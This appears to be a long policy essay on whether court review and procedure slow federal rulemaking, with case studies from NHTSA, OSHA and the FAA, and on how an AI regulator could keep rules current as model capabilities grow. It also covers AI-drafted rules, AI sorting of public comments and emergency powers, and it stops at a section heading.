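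The timing is good evidence against the idea that one judgment paralysed the agency, but the court helped cause the political backlash that Coglianese offers as an alternative explanation. Mashaw and Harfst point out in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* that the Chrysler ruling struck down the parts of the rule on airbags and automatic belts but left the interlock provision in place. Carmakers installed interlocks, drivers hated them, and Congress intervened.

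The 2% figure is also less reassuring than it looks, because it includes minor amendments as well as ambitious rules. When NHTSA returned to rulemaking around 2000, it mostly required technologies that carmakers were already installing, such as electronic stability control, so they had no reason to sue. An agency that avoids difficult rules will rarely lose in court, so a low rate of litigation can result from deterrence.

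Mashaw and Harfst no longer put most of the blame on judges, however. They call the quiet years from about 1986 to 2002 "massively over-determined," meaning that several causes might each have been enough to produce them. White House officials delayed rules, the agency's political leaders had little enthusiasm for its mission, and a powerful House committee chairman blocked attempts to revive it.

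### Why workplace safety standards take so long

The other usual example is GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), which examined 58 significant standards that OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010. The standards took an average of seven years and nine months from the first public sign of work to the final rule. The quickest took 15 months and the slowest, on scaffolds, took 19 years.

| Decade | Standards finished | Average months in total | Average months after the proposal |
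|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 24 | 70 | 30 |
| 1990s | 23 | 118 | 50 |
| 2000s | 10 | 91 | 36 |

OSHA finished the remaining standard in 2010. These averages leave out projects that were still under way, including a silica standard OSHA had been working on since 1997, so they understate how long its projects take.

The experts and officials GAO interviewed named three main causes: strict court review, procedures that presidents and Congress had added since 1980, and changes in OSHA's own priorities. Court review is unusually demanding for OSHA because its statute requires "substantial evidence" and judges have held that the agency must show that a standard is technically and economically feasible in each industry. OSHA staff therefore visit workplaces across the country, usually only with the employer's consent. An AI regulator with a differently worded statute could avoid much of this burden.

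Other delays arise before any judge is involved. An executive order requires OSHA to estimate costs and benefits. For many of its standards, OSHA must also spend several months consulting a panel of small businesses, which most agencies do not have to do. If it wants to survey an industry, it needs approval from the White House budget office, which takes at least a year. The same office reviews the draft rule. The executive order normally allows 90 days for this review, but the office held the silica proposal from February 2011 to August 2013.

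Comparing agencies also suggests that courts cause only part of the delay. The Washington Times (2012) reported that OSHA took about 50% longer than EPA to make rules, and at least twice as long as the Department of Transportation. Companies can sue all three. OSHA's stricter legal test may explain some of the gap, but its staffing, its procedures and the range of industries it covers probably matter too.

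Changes of priority are the hardest cause of delay to measure. Revae Moran, who led GAO's work, said that nobody had documented the effect of shifting priorities, which usually follow a change of administration. OSHA took more than nine years to propose the scaffold standard and almost ten more to finish it. Moran said such a long delay "doesn't necessarily make sense," according to Safety+Health's *A delayed process*.

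Congress or the courts had set time frames for nine of the 58 standards, and OSHA finished those in an average of 55 months, about half the time it took for the others. This suggests that an agency can move faster when it has to prioritize a rule. But Congress also exempted at least three of the nine from some procedures, such as taking comments on a proposal, so the time frames may not explain the whole difference.

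In the Center for Progressive Reform's *The Human Cost of Regulatory Ossification*, McGarity blames both judges for applying hard-look review and presidents and Congress for adding analytical requirements. If Congress exempted frontier AI rules from hard-look review, the agency would still need staff, a cost estimate and White House approval.

### What counts of rules can and cannot show

Studies that count rules across whole departments find less sign of ossification. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee 2012) covers all 2,792 proposals that the Department of the Interior, whose subjects include mining, endangered species and national parks, put out for comment from 1950 to 1990. The department's annual output rose by more than half after 1975, when ossification had supposedly set in. It finished about 89% of its proposals before 1975 and 88% afterward.

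Rulemaking did become slower. Before 1976 the department finished about 80% of its successful proposals within 200 days, and afterwards only about 40%. Even in the later period, it finished about 65% within a year and 90% within two. Yackee and Yackee consider this tolerable, since McGarity himself had treated one to two years as the normal time for a rulemaking before ossification.

Other counts gave similar results. Coglianese cites Anne Joseph O'Connell's study of federal rulemaking from 1983 to 2003, which concluded that the administrative state "is not significantly ossified." An earlier study by Yackee and Yackee found that agencies with more litigation issued rules somewhat faster than others. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) said these results turn the ossification thesis "on its head." The finding about litigation does not mean that lawsuits speed up rulemaking,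 because an agency that issues many rules quickly may also attract more of them.

Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that these studies test a claim nobody should make, that ossification affects most rules. Most of the thousands of rules that agencies issue each year are uncontroversial, and agencies can finish them quickly. Ossification affects the hundred or so with the largest economic effects, which would probably include a binding rule on frontier models.

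Pierce also objects to measuring a rule's duration from its proposal. Courts reject final rules that the proposal did not foreshadow, so an agency may have to nearly finish a rule before proposing it. For the 90 air toxics rules that Wagner and colleagues studied, EPA worked for an average of four years before the proposal and one and a half years after it. Pierce applies that ratio to the Interior rules and suggests that most took six to eight years in total. That estimate is too high. Many Interior rules were far simpler than an emission standard for a whole industry, and most took less than the two years after the proposal that his calculation assumes. He argues more convincingly that the Interior figures are weak evidence about major rules. He concedes that nobody has systematically studied a large sample of major rules.

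A deeper problem is that nobody can count the rules that agencies never proposed. Suppose an agency issues 90 minor rules and 10 major ones a year. After losing a big case, it gives up eight of the major rules and issues 20 more minor ones instead. Its output rises from 100 rules to 112, its completion rate holds steady and its average speed probably improves, even though it has abandoned most of its major rules. Yackee and Yackee acknowledge that they could not test for this.

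Individual cases can reveal such gaps where a hazard was well known and the agency had a clear power to act. After losing the asbestos case in 1991, EPA did not restrict another chemical under the same provision for 28 years. That is strong evidence of deterrence, but much of the deterrence came from the statute's "least burdensome" test. Scholars also tend to study famous defeats, which are a poor guide to how often an ordinary loss deters an agency. *Ossification Revisited* (Jordan, 2000) concluded that the effect of review may be less severe than critics claim, although it may dissuade agencies from attempting complex rules.

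### Longer explanations and a proposed remedy

The evidence is strongest for the first link in the chain, that fear of reversal leads to longer explanations. Phillips and Moffa report that the average federal rule took up about two pages of the Federal Register in the 1970s and now takes up about ten. Nearly all the variation in length comes from the preamble, the part that explains the rule. In 2010 EPA used about 900 words to describe its legal authority for a rule on air pollution that crosses state borders. When it proposed a revision ten years later, it used about 2,500. Its 2015 plan to cut carbon emissions from power plants had 14 pages on legal authority, citing more than 20 court cases. Phillips and Moffa compare this section to a lawyer's brief and note that it gives opponents extra months to prepare their answer.

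Moffa's earlier research found no significant relationship between the length of a preamble and the rule's chance of surviving in court. However, agencies may write the longest preambles for the rules most likely to lose, and those rules might have done even worse with shorter ones.

Phillips and Moffa want agencies to publish shorter explanations and to rely in court on "regulatory history", meaning the memoranda, emails and meeting notes that staff produced while writing the rule, with sworn statements where necessary. Judges would still apply hard-look review and reject reasons that lawyers invented afterwards, because these documents would show what officials thought at the time. The proposal is a compromise between scholars who would let agencies defend rules with new reasons and those, such as Kevin Stack, who value long preambles because the public can learn from them how a rule is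 meant to work.

For a frontier AI rule, this could save a good deal of work, because the agency could give the court a technical memo on why it rejected a lower compute threshold instead of rewriting the memo for publication. But the remedy has drawbacks that Phillips and Moffa underestimate. Commenters cannot correct an error in a memo they have never seen, which was the problem in *Portland Cement*. If an agency may choose which emails to reveal, it will choose the helpful ones, and challengers will demand the rest. Staff who expect a judge to read their emails may also stop expressing doubts in them.

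An agency also cannot use internal documents to supply analysis that nobody did. Phillips and Moffa think the SEC could easily have answered the Fifth Circuit's criticisms of its share buyback rule with files it already had. But the SEC failed to repair the rule in the 30 days the court gave it. Its files may have been less complete than Phillips and Moffa suppose, or 30 days may have been too short to turn them into an adequate reply.

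### Does procedure also restrain deregulation?

In *The Procedure Fetish*, Nicholas Bagley goes further than McGarity. He argues that procedure tends to favour whoever benefits from the status quo, and that the public judges a government partly by whether it solves problems. Lawyers tend to assume that each added procedure makes an agency more legitimate and accountable. Bagley wants them to ask whether a procedure's benefits outweigh its drawbacks before they defend it.

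Frazier, in *From Paralysis to Progress*, applies similar reasoning to AI. He gives the example of zoning hearings, where homeowners turn up to oppose new housing but the people who would live in it do not. He proposes a "strong presumption of procedure-induced paralysis" when legislators consider new requirements for AI. However, his examples are mainly audits and reports that states would demand from developers, whereas Bagley is concerned with the procedures that bind the government. Relaxing those procedures would make it easier for an agency to impose the requirements that Frazier opposes.

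Dropping the evidentiary requirement would also make it easier to remove protections. The airbag requirement survived because NHTSA had to justify revoking it. In 2017 the D.C. Circuit blocked EPA's 90-day suspension of limits on methane leaks from oil and gas wells because the agency hadn't followed the proper procedure. People who want strict AI rules might welcome such duties under an administration that wanted to abolish the rules.

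Recent changes have tested this restraint. In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to identify at least ten existing rules for repeal whenever they proposed a new one. In February he brought independent regulators such as the SEC under White House review. In April he told agencies to repeal rules that were unlawful under ten recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Ohio v. EPA*, in which the Court had faulted the EPA for not answering a comment. He told them to make these repeals without notice and comment where the good cause exception allowed. The White House reasoned that comments are unnecessary when the law leaves an agency no choice.

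This reasoning works for a rule that a court has specifically declared unlawful. It is much weaker when officials infer from a general decision such as *Loper Bright* that some other rule must also be invalid, because that rule's validity is still in dispute and commenters may have useful things to say about it. Chief Justice Roberts wrote in *Loper Bright* that the ruling did not call into question earlier cases upholding agency actions under *Chevron*.

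Agencies have used other shortcuts. In February 2025 the White House Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its decades-old rules on environmental impact studies through an interim final rule, and invited comments only after issuing it. The council confirmed the repeal in January 2026. In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services dropped its 1971 policy of taking comments on rules about grants, benefits and contracts, which section 553 exempts from the comment requirement. The Interior Department had adopted a similar policy in 1958, which Yackee and Yackee think explains the early growth in the department's rulemaking. In October 2025 the White House's review office set a normal limit of 28 days for reviewing most deregulatory actions, and 14 days for repeals of rules it considered plainly unlawful. By comparison, OSHA's silica proposal had spent two and a half years under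 review there.

The government still takes public comment on some rule changes. EPA took comments on its plan to withdraw its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, perhaps because it expected to have to defend such an important repeal in court.

Procedure therefore restrains deregulation, but unevenly. An agency must build a record to repeal a rule formally, but it can often just stop enforcing one, as Commerce did with the AI Diffusion rule. Bagley's view that procedure favours inaction holds even in the period when his critics most value the protection procedure offers.

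### Guidance, letters and deals

The last step is the move to less formal tools, and NHTSA is again an example. Mashaw and Harfst describe how it came to rely on safety ratings, voluntary agreements and guidelines, none of which a company can easily challenge in court. In 2016, for instance, 20 carmakers promised to fit automatic emergency braking to nearly all new cars by 2022, which NHTSA expected to be three years sooner than under a rule. In 2024 the agency issued a binding, more demanding standard and gave companies until 2029 to comply. The 2016 deal probably brought the technology to drivers sooner, but it set a lower standard and nobody could enforce it.

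It is harder to show that agencies generally behave this way, or that they do so because they fear judges. Connor Raso found that agencies did not often use guidance documents to avoid rulemaking, and Yackee and Yackee cite his research on guidance among the reasons for doubting the ossification thesis. Much guidance answers companies' questions about existing rules. Counting guidance documents does not separate these from the ones that replace a rule, and counting rules does not show how many were never issued.

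Ossification does not explain the June 2026 letter to Anthropic well, although the letter looks like a clear case of avoidance. Export-control rules are exempt from hard-look review too, so Commerce could have issued a general rule on advanced models, as it did with the AI Diffusion rule. It must have preferred a letter for other reasons, such as speed, secrecy or the wish to act against one company. Exempting rules from hard-look review would not have removed these reasons.

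The thesis would matter more if Congress created an AI regulator and applied hard-look review only to its rules. Officials could then save years of work by sending developers letters or negotiating promises with them instead of writing rules. Congress could reduce that temptation by making the letters reviewable too and requiring the agency to publish any agreement it reaches with a developer, and the agency could still act quickly.

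## Can a record be built as fast as AI changes?

An agency that writes a rule instead of sending a letter may finish it after the models it was written for are obsolete. *Designing Policymaking Mechanisms for Regulatory Dynamism* (Cohen, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) cites a GAO study of 16 rules, which took about four years on average to complete. AI developers recently released six models in three months.

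METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has a measure that helps to compare the two speeds. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would need. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. If that continues for t months, the horizon grows by a factor of

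2^(t ÷ 3.6)

Some bills in Congress set deadlines of 180 days. The horizon would roughly triple in that time. Over 30 months, which would be quick for a major rule, it would grow more than 300-fold.

| Doubling time | Growth in 180 days | Growth in 30 months | Growth in four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (METR's latest estimate) | 3.1 times | 320 times | 10,000 times |
| 4 months (about 10% slower) | 2.8 times | 180 times | 4,100 times |
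| 7 months (slow end of METR's earlier trend) | 1.8 times | 20 times | 120 times |

The 180-day figures are fairly close together, but a small error in the doubling time greatly changes the four-year figure. When ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error in the human completion times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

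Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours in November, so another 30 months of the trend would bring them to tasks that take a person more than four working years. In January, one of the measure's main authors called speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught" (METR, 2026). Projects that long usually involve working with other people, and METR's tasks did not. An agency could reasonably tell a court that models will improve a great deal while it writes a rule, but it could not defend the 320-fold figure.

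### What the measure leaves out

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. In a January post, METR reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision. METR also warned that a longer horizon does not translate directly into more automation, since a model that fails less often may fail in ways that take people longer to fix.

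Progress may be slower where success is hard to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, which companies have targeted in training. METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that METR staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

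*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, time horizons projected from METR's chart were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Those projections estimate a model's horizon from its scores on other benchmarks, so the gap is partly evidence against the extrapolation rather than against METR's own measurements.

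The trend is directly relevant to a rule about hacking because METR tests cybersecurity skills. It is much less informative about how quickly models are getting better at helping a novice make a biological weapon. It also measures what models can do, and many of the duties in a safety rule do not depend on capabilities.

### Which parts of a rule go out of date

Some provisions of the hypothetical frontier model rule might need changing every year, while others could last for decades. The speeds in this table are judgements rather than measurements.

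| Provision | What would make it obsolete | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10²⁶ operations | Better algorithms, or more training after the main run | Fast |
| A named test with a pass mark | Models reach the top of the scale | Fast |
| A specified safeguard | Attackers learn to get around it | Often fast |
| Duty to test for hacking and biological risks | New kinds of danger | Slow |
| Duty to report serious incidents within 15 days | New kinds of incident that the definition misses | Slow |
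| Duty to keep test records and explain release decisions | Very little | Slow |

METR's tests show how quickly a test named in a rule can become outdated. METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025 and later enlarged the set of tasks. By May 2026 it was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and that November it added longer tasks. A rule that named the original tasks would take effect in September 2027 if an agency had started it in March 2025 and taken 30 months to finish it.

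Replacing a test is also expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* gives the example of 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two specialists attempt each task would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million, not including the cost of designing the tasks.

Ordinary rulemaking is a poor way to keep a number current. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) describes EPA's recent revision of its air quality standard for fine particles, in which the agency took three years to change one number, received 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble. METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete, doubles ten times in three years.

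The agency could reduce this problem by writing the lasting duties into the rule and leaving the choice of tests to guidance. The rule might require developers to use tests that can still distinguish between the strongest current models, and the agency would publish a list of tests it considers suitable. It could update the list without taking comments as long as the list was not binding. But developers would be less certain about what was enough, and could argue over whether an easier test also met the standard. The agency could not move the compute threshold into guidance, because the threshold determines who must comply.

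Courts accept that a record will become outdated. In *Vermont Yankee*, the Supreme Court repeated an older warning that agencies would never finish a proceeding if every new fact entitled the parties to another hearing. A model released the week before a final rule would not usually invalidate the rule, but the agency would have to answer a commenter who had shown months earlier that the rule's threshold was failing.

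### Using AI to write rules and sort comments

If AI is improving this quickly, agencies might use it to build records faster. ProPublica's *Government by AI?* reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini and had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule. The department wanted to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told staff that they did not need a perfect rule or even a very good one, just one that was "good enough."

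The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump set up to cut spending and regulation, used AI to find rules to repeal. Its tool, SweetREX, compares regulations with the statutes behind them and flags text that the statutes do not require. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that DOGE's deregulation tool had reviewed 1,083 sections of housing regulations in under two weeks. A housing department employee told the Post that the tool had misread the law in several places. Such a mistake could lead a court to overturn a repeal after *Loper Bright*, since judges now decide for themselves what a statute means.

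Agencies more commonly use AI to sort comments. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) count at least seven federal agencies that report using AI to help analyse comments. The Office of Head Start, which runs a programme for young children from poor families, published the code it used to analyse comments on a 2024 proposal.

AI can probably save months of drafting and reading, but those are only part of the work. Suppose a major rule takes 48 months, including 12 for drafting and analysing comments. If AI cut those 12 months to two, the rule would still take 38, because officials would have to obtain companies' data, run tests, estimate costs, wait for comments and get White House approval. AI can help run the tests, but METR's experience suggests that people still have to design them.

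Outsiders could save time as well. A campaign group might use a model to search thousands of test transcripts for any that contradict a developer's summary, work that previously required a team of scientists. Companies can pay for better systems and more computing time, but Caputo argues that ordinary participants may still gain more because they start with so little.

### Can models anticipate what the public will say?

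Spangher and colleagues built DOCKET, a dataset of 42.3 million comments, 17,198 proposed rules and 22,400 final rules from 44 federal agencies between 2016 and 2026. They used language models to split the rules into individual requirements and the comments into separate claims. They then linked each claim to the requirement it addressed, the agency's reply and any change in the final text.

About 30% of the comments contained specialised material. When agencies modified a requirement, they directly adopted the wording of about 11% of the linked comments, and when they added a new one, they adopted the wording of 26%. These figures come from a model's labels, although human reviewers confirmed 80% of a sample of the direct adoptions. The figures suggest that comments matter more than Love's study of agencies' citations implied, but similar wording does not prove that a comment caused the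 change.

The researchers also built a benchmark, DOCKETBench, from 558 of the rulemakings. They gave each proposal to five language models and asked how it should change, then compared the answers with what people had written. GPT-4o mini, one of the five models, judged whether two claims matched.

Only 18% to 30% of the models' claims matched one that a person had made. The models imitated the form of a comment much better, with 65% to 82% of their arguments' framing and style matching something in the real comments. They addressed 78% to 99% of a proposal's requirements, whereas people concentrated on 46%. About 60% of the claims from one model, GPT-5 mini, were about procedure, compared with 16% of people's claims. It opposed proposals outright in 5% of its claims, while people did so in 30%.

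The benchmark also recorded how often a model took the same position as a real commenter when both addressed the same point. The next table shows the groups that three of the models agreed with most and least.

| Model | Most agreement | Least agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Government bodies, 68% | Labour unions, 38% |
| GPT-5 | Industry, 68% | Labour unions, 61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Government bodies, 47% | Labour unions, 26% |

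Other human commenters also disagreed with unions more than with any other group, but the models' comments did so even more often. Asking a model to write as a union representative changed its tone and stance but added few of the arguments that unions make. Giving GPT-5 relevant facts from other comments worked better, raising the share of its claims that matched a person's from 18% to 25%.

These results are a good reason not to replace a comment period with a simulation. They are weaker evidence about today's best systems, because the strongest model in the study was GPT-5, run at low reasoning effort, and developers have released much more capable models since. A claim that no commenter made may also be a useful new point, because DOCKETBench measures resemblance to real comments, not the quality of the advice.

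### Skewed summaries, missed comments and borrowed reasons

Spangher and colleagues worry that a model summarising 100,000 comments would give officials the view of a typical lawyer, which they already have. That is plausible, but DOCKETBench does not test it, because its models had to invent comments without seeing the real ones, whereas a model writing a summary can read them. An agency could check for bias by having staff summarise a random sample by hand and comparing how their summary and the model's represent unions, companies and private citizens.

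A missed comment is a greater legal danger. The APA requires an agency to consider the relevant material that people submit, but does not require a senior official to read every page. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear," but accepted that subordinates could sift and analyse the evidence first. An agency would argue that software is doing the same job, but that argument would be weak if the software discarded an important objection and nobody noticed.

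Even a very accurate tool could miss a significant comment. Suppose a docket contains 50 significant comments and the tool has a 98% chance of finding each one. If the errors are independent, the chance that it finds them all is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. One unanswered comment was enough to halt EPA's ozone plan in *Ohio*. DOCKET extracted usable text from only about 71% of its comments, partly because some files were unreachable or unreadable. An agency has to open such files, even though researchers can leave them out. Using AI to group comments and decide the order in which staff read them would be safer than letting it decide which ones they never see.

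AI also makes it easy to produce reasons that no official held. A political appointee could decide to repeal a rule and then ask a model for 50 pages of justification. Under *Chenery*, an agency must defend its decision with the reasons it gave at the time, and the model's reasons would qualify because they would be in the record before anyone sued. Judges rarely ask what officials were thinking without strong evidence of bad faith, so they might never learn that the reasons were written after the decision was made.

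Human lawyers have always been able to write reasons for a decision already made. An official who reads a draft, tests it against the evidence and adopts it can honestly call the reasons the agency's own, but the 30-day target at the Department of Transportation leaves little time for that checking. Saved prompts could show whether a model was asked to analyse the options or to defend a choice already made. Challengers would want to see the prompts, and agencies would probably argue that they are confidential internal deliberations.

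### Are AI-written comments flooding agencies?

A language model can write thousands of different comments cheaply. To test whether an agency would notice, Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early model in 2019 to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them through a federal website. They made up more than half of the comments the government received. In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions*, Weiss reported that people could not reliably tell the generated comments from human ones.

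That experiment proved that flooding was possible, but it is much harder to establish how often it happens. Caputo writes that AI-generated comments are already flooding rulemakings, but the only source he cites is a January 2023 article on whether ChatGPT would cause this. Spangher and colleagues discuss the danger but don't measure how many of their 42.3 million comments AI wrote. Mass campaigns do happen. The FCC received about 25 million comments on its 2017 net neutrality proposal, but most came from templates and older software.

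A developer that files 2,000 distinct technical objections, at least one for each requirement in a rule, is a more serious threat to an AI regulator than thousands of identical messages, which need only one answer. DOCKETBench suggests that models' claims already cover a rule this widely, although those claims tended to be general and poorly supported. The agency could dismiss many of them under *Portland Cement*, because commenters are expected to show why an alleged mistake matters. More capable models may be able to meet that test.

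Caputo recommends verifying that each commenter is a real person, counting form letters only as a sign of public interest, and flagging near-identical AI-written comments from a single source. The House of Representatives passed a bill on computer-generated comments in May 2024, but it did not become law. Identity checks would block comments from fake citizens, but not AI-written objections that a real company files under its own name. They shouldn't block those objections, because a good objection deserves an answer even if an AI wrote it. An agency could instead limit the length of each submission and ask commenters to rank their objections, if Congress also allowed courts to ignore the ones left out.

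### Rulemaking in repeated rounds

Cohen and her co-authors, in a preliminary paper for Georgetown University's law school, want Congress to replace parts of the APA for the digital economy. They would abolish its rarely used procedure for making rules through trial-like hearings, and the special procedures that slow the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection rules. They would keep ordinary notice and comment but change it in two ways.

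Agencies would gain "leeway to defer regulated industry objections" until later rounds of rulemaking had made the record clearer. They would also have to update their rules periodically and would get the money to do it. A rule would not expire if the agency missed an update, on the grounds that automatic expiry would worsen the paralysis the proposal is meant to cure.

For less certain measures, Congress could authorise what the paper calls policy sandboxes. In these, the regulator would try out stricter oversight, whereas most regulatory sandboxes relax the rules so that companies can experiment. The regulator would invite comments on its plan, then document the policy behind the experiment, the settings it intended to adjust and how often it would assess the results. It could not hand control to a contractor or an industry committee. Inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs,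 could reconstruct what officials had done, and people could still challenge the programme in court.

An AI regulator could start with reporting duties and a provisional threshold, collect a year of results and then revise the threshold. This approach suits a field where early rules produce much of the evidence for later ones. But at the growth rate METR currently measures, time horizons would increase about tenfold between annual updates, so the agency still couldn't rely too heavily on any single number.

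The power to defer objections is the riskiest part of the plan. A developer might spend millions on a test while the agency postponed answering evidence that the test did not work. Agencies could defer objections only from regulated companies, although a university's objection could be just as premature. The paper does not specify how long an agency may wait, so officials who wanted to punish a company could put off its best arguments indefinitely. It also does not specify what a court should do in the meantime, and it leaves the detailed legal safeguards to later work.

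Congress could let an agency postpone answering only those objections that new data would help resolve, and require an answer by a fixed date. An agency could reasonably wait for a year of reports before deciding whether the 10²⁶ threshold is too low. It should not be able to postpone answering a claim that it lacks statutory authority or that its test contains an arithmetic error, because more data would not change the answer.

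### The Model and System Dossier

Caputo's proposal leaves the APA's basic procedure in place and adds to the record. When an agency relies on an AI system to make a rule or decide a case, it would have to include a "Model and System Dossier" describing that system. The dossier covers AI that the agency uses, not the models it regulates, though the same company might make both. It would have nine parts:

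- what the system does and how much discretion people keep;
- the data used in training and operation;
- its measured performance, including differences between groups;
- attempts to make it fail, and what they found;
- plans for monitoring it in use;
- what explanations it can give for individual outputs;
- a log of changes;
- the officials responsible for it;
- limits that the supplier places on access and auditing.

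If an agency used AI to sort comments on the frontier model rule, the most useful entries in the record would be the share of objections the tool missed and whether it missed more from some groups than others. A challenger could then argue that the testing was inadequate. The supplier's terms would matter too, because if the agency used a Google model to sort criticisms of Google, people would want to know who could inspect the system and whether the agency could switch to another.

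Caputo would make the procedure for a model update depend on whether it altered outcomes, the factors behind them, the people affected or the system's basic design. A minor update would need only an entry in the log. After a material change, the agency would update the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effects. If the new version effectively changed the legal standard, the agency would have to amend the rule under the APA.

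Under what Caputo calls deference to audit, courts would presume that the technical parts of an agency's decision were reasonable if the agency had documented, tested and monitored its system and obtained independent verification. Caputo expects this to reduce the total burden because an agency could reuse one audit across many decisions.

The dossier may not save time, because each part gives opponents something new to attack. Lawyers might respond by making it as long and defensive as today's preambles. An audit of a comment-sorting tool shows only how well the tool usually works, so the agency could still have missed an important comment in a particular case. Congress could therefore let courts presume that a well-audited tool is reliable but still require the agency to answer any significant comment that a challenger shows it overlooked.

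## How can government act before the record is complete?

Even with well-tested software, an agency would need months to propose a rule, take comments and answer them. Someone could misuse a dangerous model in the meantime. Federal law already sometimes lets agencies act first and justify the action later, and two bills from July 2026 would create that power for AI specifically.

### Good cause and interim final rules

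Nearly every agency can use the good cause exception in section 553, but the D.C. Circuit has long read it narrowly. *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012) involved a strict EPA pollution limit for new diesel truck engines. One manufacturer, Navistar, had chosen a technology that could not meet the limit, and it was running out of the credits that allowed it to keep selling. EPA issued an interim final rule that let Navistar pay penalties instead. Competitors that had paid to comply sued, and the court cancelled the rule within five months because the only emergency was Navistar's, and Navistar had caused it.

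The same court was more sympathetic in *Jifry v. FAA* (2004). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had issued a rule revoking the licences of pilots whom security officials considered a threat. It did not take public comments first, although 16 months had passed since the attacks of September 11, 2001. The judges accepted that further delay could have put passengers at risk.

In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Supreme Court considered an interim final rule that required Covid-19 vaccination for staff at health facilities receiving federal money. The challengers argued that officials could have asked for public comments during the two months they spent writing the rule. Five justices let it take effect because officials had explained that issuing it before the winter flu season would prevent infections and deaths.

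An AI agency would need a similarly specific reason, such as a jailbreak that attackers were already using. A general statement that AI moves quickly would probably fail because it would apply to every AI rule.

Comments that arrive after a rule takes effect may also have less influence. GAO reported in 2012 that, of the 123 major rules in its sample that agencies had issued without first proposing them, agencies asked for comments afterward on 77 but did not always respond to them. In *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020), the Supreme Court declined to ask whether officials had kept an open mind between an interim rule and the final one, because it was enough that they had followed the required steps.

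### Emergency standards for workplaces

Congress gave OSHA a faster alternative to its ordinary rulemaking. The agency can issue an emergency temporary standard without public comment if workers face "grave danger" from a harmful substance or a new hazard and the standard is necessary to protect them. The standard binds employers immediately and also serves as the proposal for a permanent one, which OSHA is supposed to finish within six months.

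OSHA used this power only nine times before Covid-19. Opponents challenged six of those standards in court, and judges upheld only one in full, according to the Supreme Court in *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA* (2022).

One of the defeats was *Asbestos Information Association v. OSHA* (1984). OSHA had cut the asbestos limit from 2 fibres per cubic centimetre of air to 0.5, and estimated that six months at the lower limit would eventually save about 80 lives. The Fifth Circuit blocked the standard. The estimate came from a mathematical model that nobody outside the agency had been able to criticise, and OSHA might have achieved much of the benefit by enforcing its existing rules on respirators. A forecast of AI catastrophe would be far more uncertain than OSHA's model of asbestos deaths, so a statute with the same wording would give an AI regulator little protection in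 court.

The 2022 case concerned a standard that required large employers to have their staff vaccinated or tested, and covered about 84 million workers. The Supreme Court blocked it by six votes to three, mainly because the majority thought Congress had given OSHA power over workplace hazards, not over public health generally. Better evidence of the danger would not have solved that problem. OSHA had also issued an emergency standard for health care in June 2021, but withdrew most of it in December because it could not finish the permanent version in six months.

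### Aircraft and pipelines

The FAA acts quickly much more often. When it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive, a binding rule that tells owners what to inspect, repair or stop doing. It can skip the comment period for urgent directives. On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The next day the FAA grounded 171 aircraft until their operators had inspected them.

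An urgent order can still be inadequate. A Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond if the plane's automatic controls pushed its nose down, but it let the planes keep flying. A second crash killed 157 people in Ethiopia the following March. The FAA then grounded the model under a separate emergency power, which gave it time to build a proper record while engineers and investigators worked out what had gone wrong. In August 2020 it proposed mandatory repairs and training for public comment, and it published the final directive that November.

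AI regulators would find this example hard to copy. The FAA approves each aircraft design before anyone flies it, so it already holds much of the engineering data when something goes wrong. All aircraft of one type also share the same parts. An AI agency without a legal right to examine models would enter an emergency with little more than the developer's account.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) can issue a security directive without first seeking public comment if it decides it must act immediately. A directive expires after 90 days unless a board of senior officials from several departments ratifies it. TSA used this power after criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline's computers in May 2021, leading the company to close a pipeline that supplied nearly half of the East Coast's fuel. Within three weeks, TSA required pipeline companies to report cyberattacks within 12 hours.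 A second directive in July ordered specific technical protections, most of which TSA kept secret.

Pipeline operators complained that some of these measures did not suit their equipment, and in 2022 TSA replaced many of them with broader security goals. Public comments might have led TSA to make this change earlier. TSA kept renewing the requirements and did not propose a permanent rule until November 2024, three and a half years after the attack. The board's approval kept the directives from expiring but did not require TSA to respond to the public.

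### The FRONTIER Act's ordinary rules

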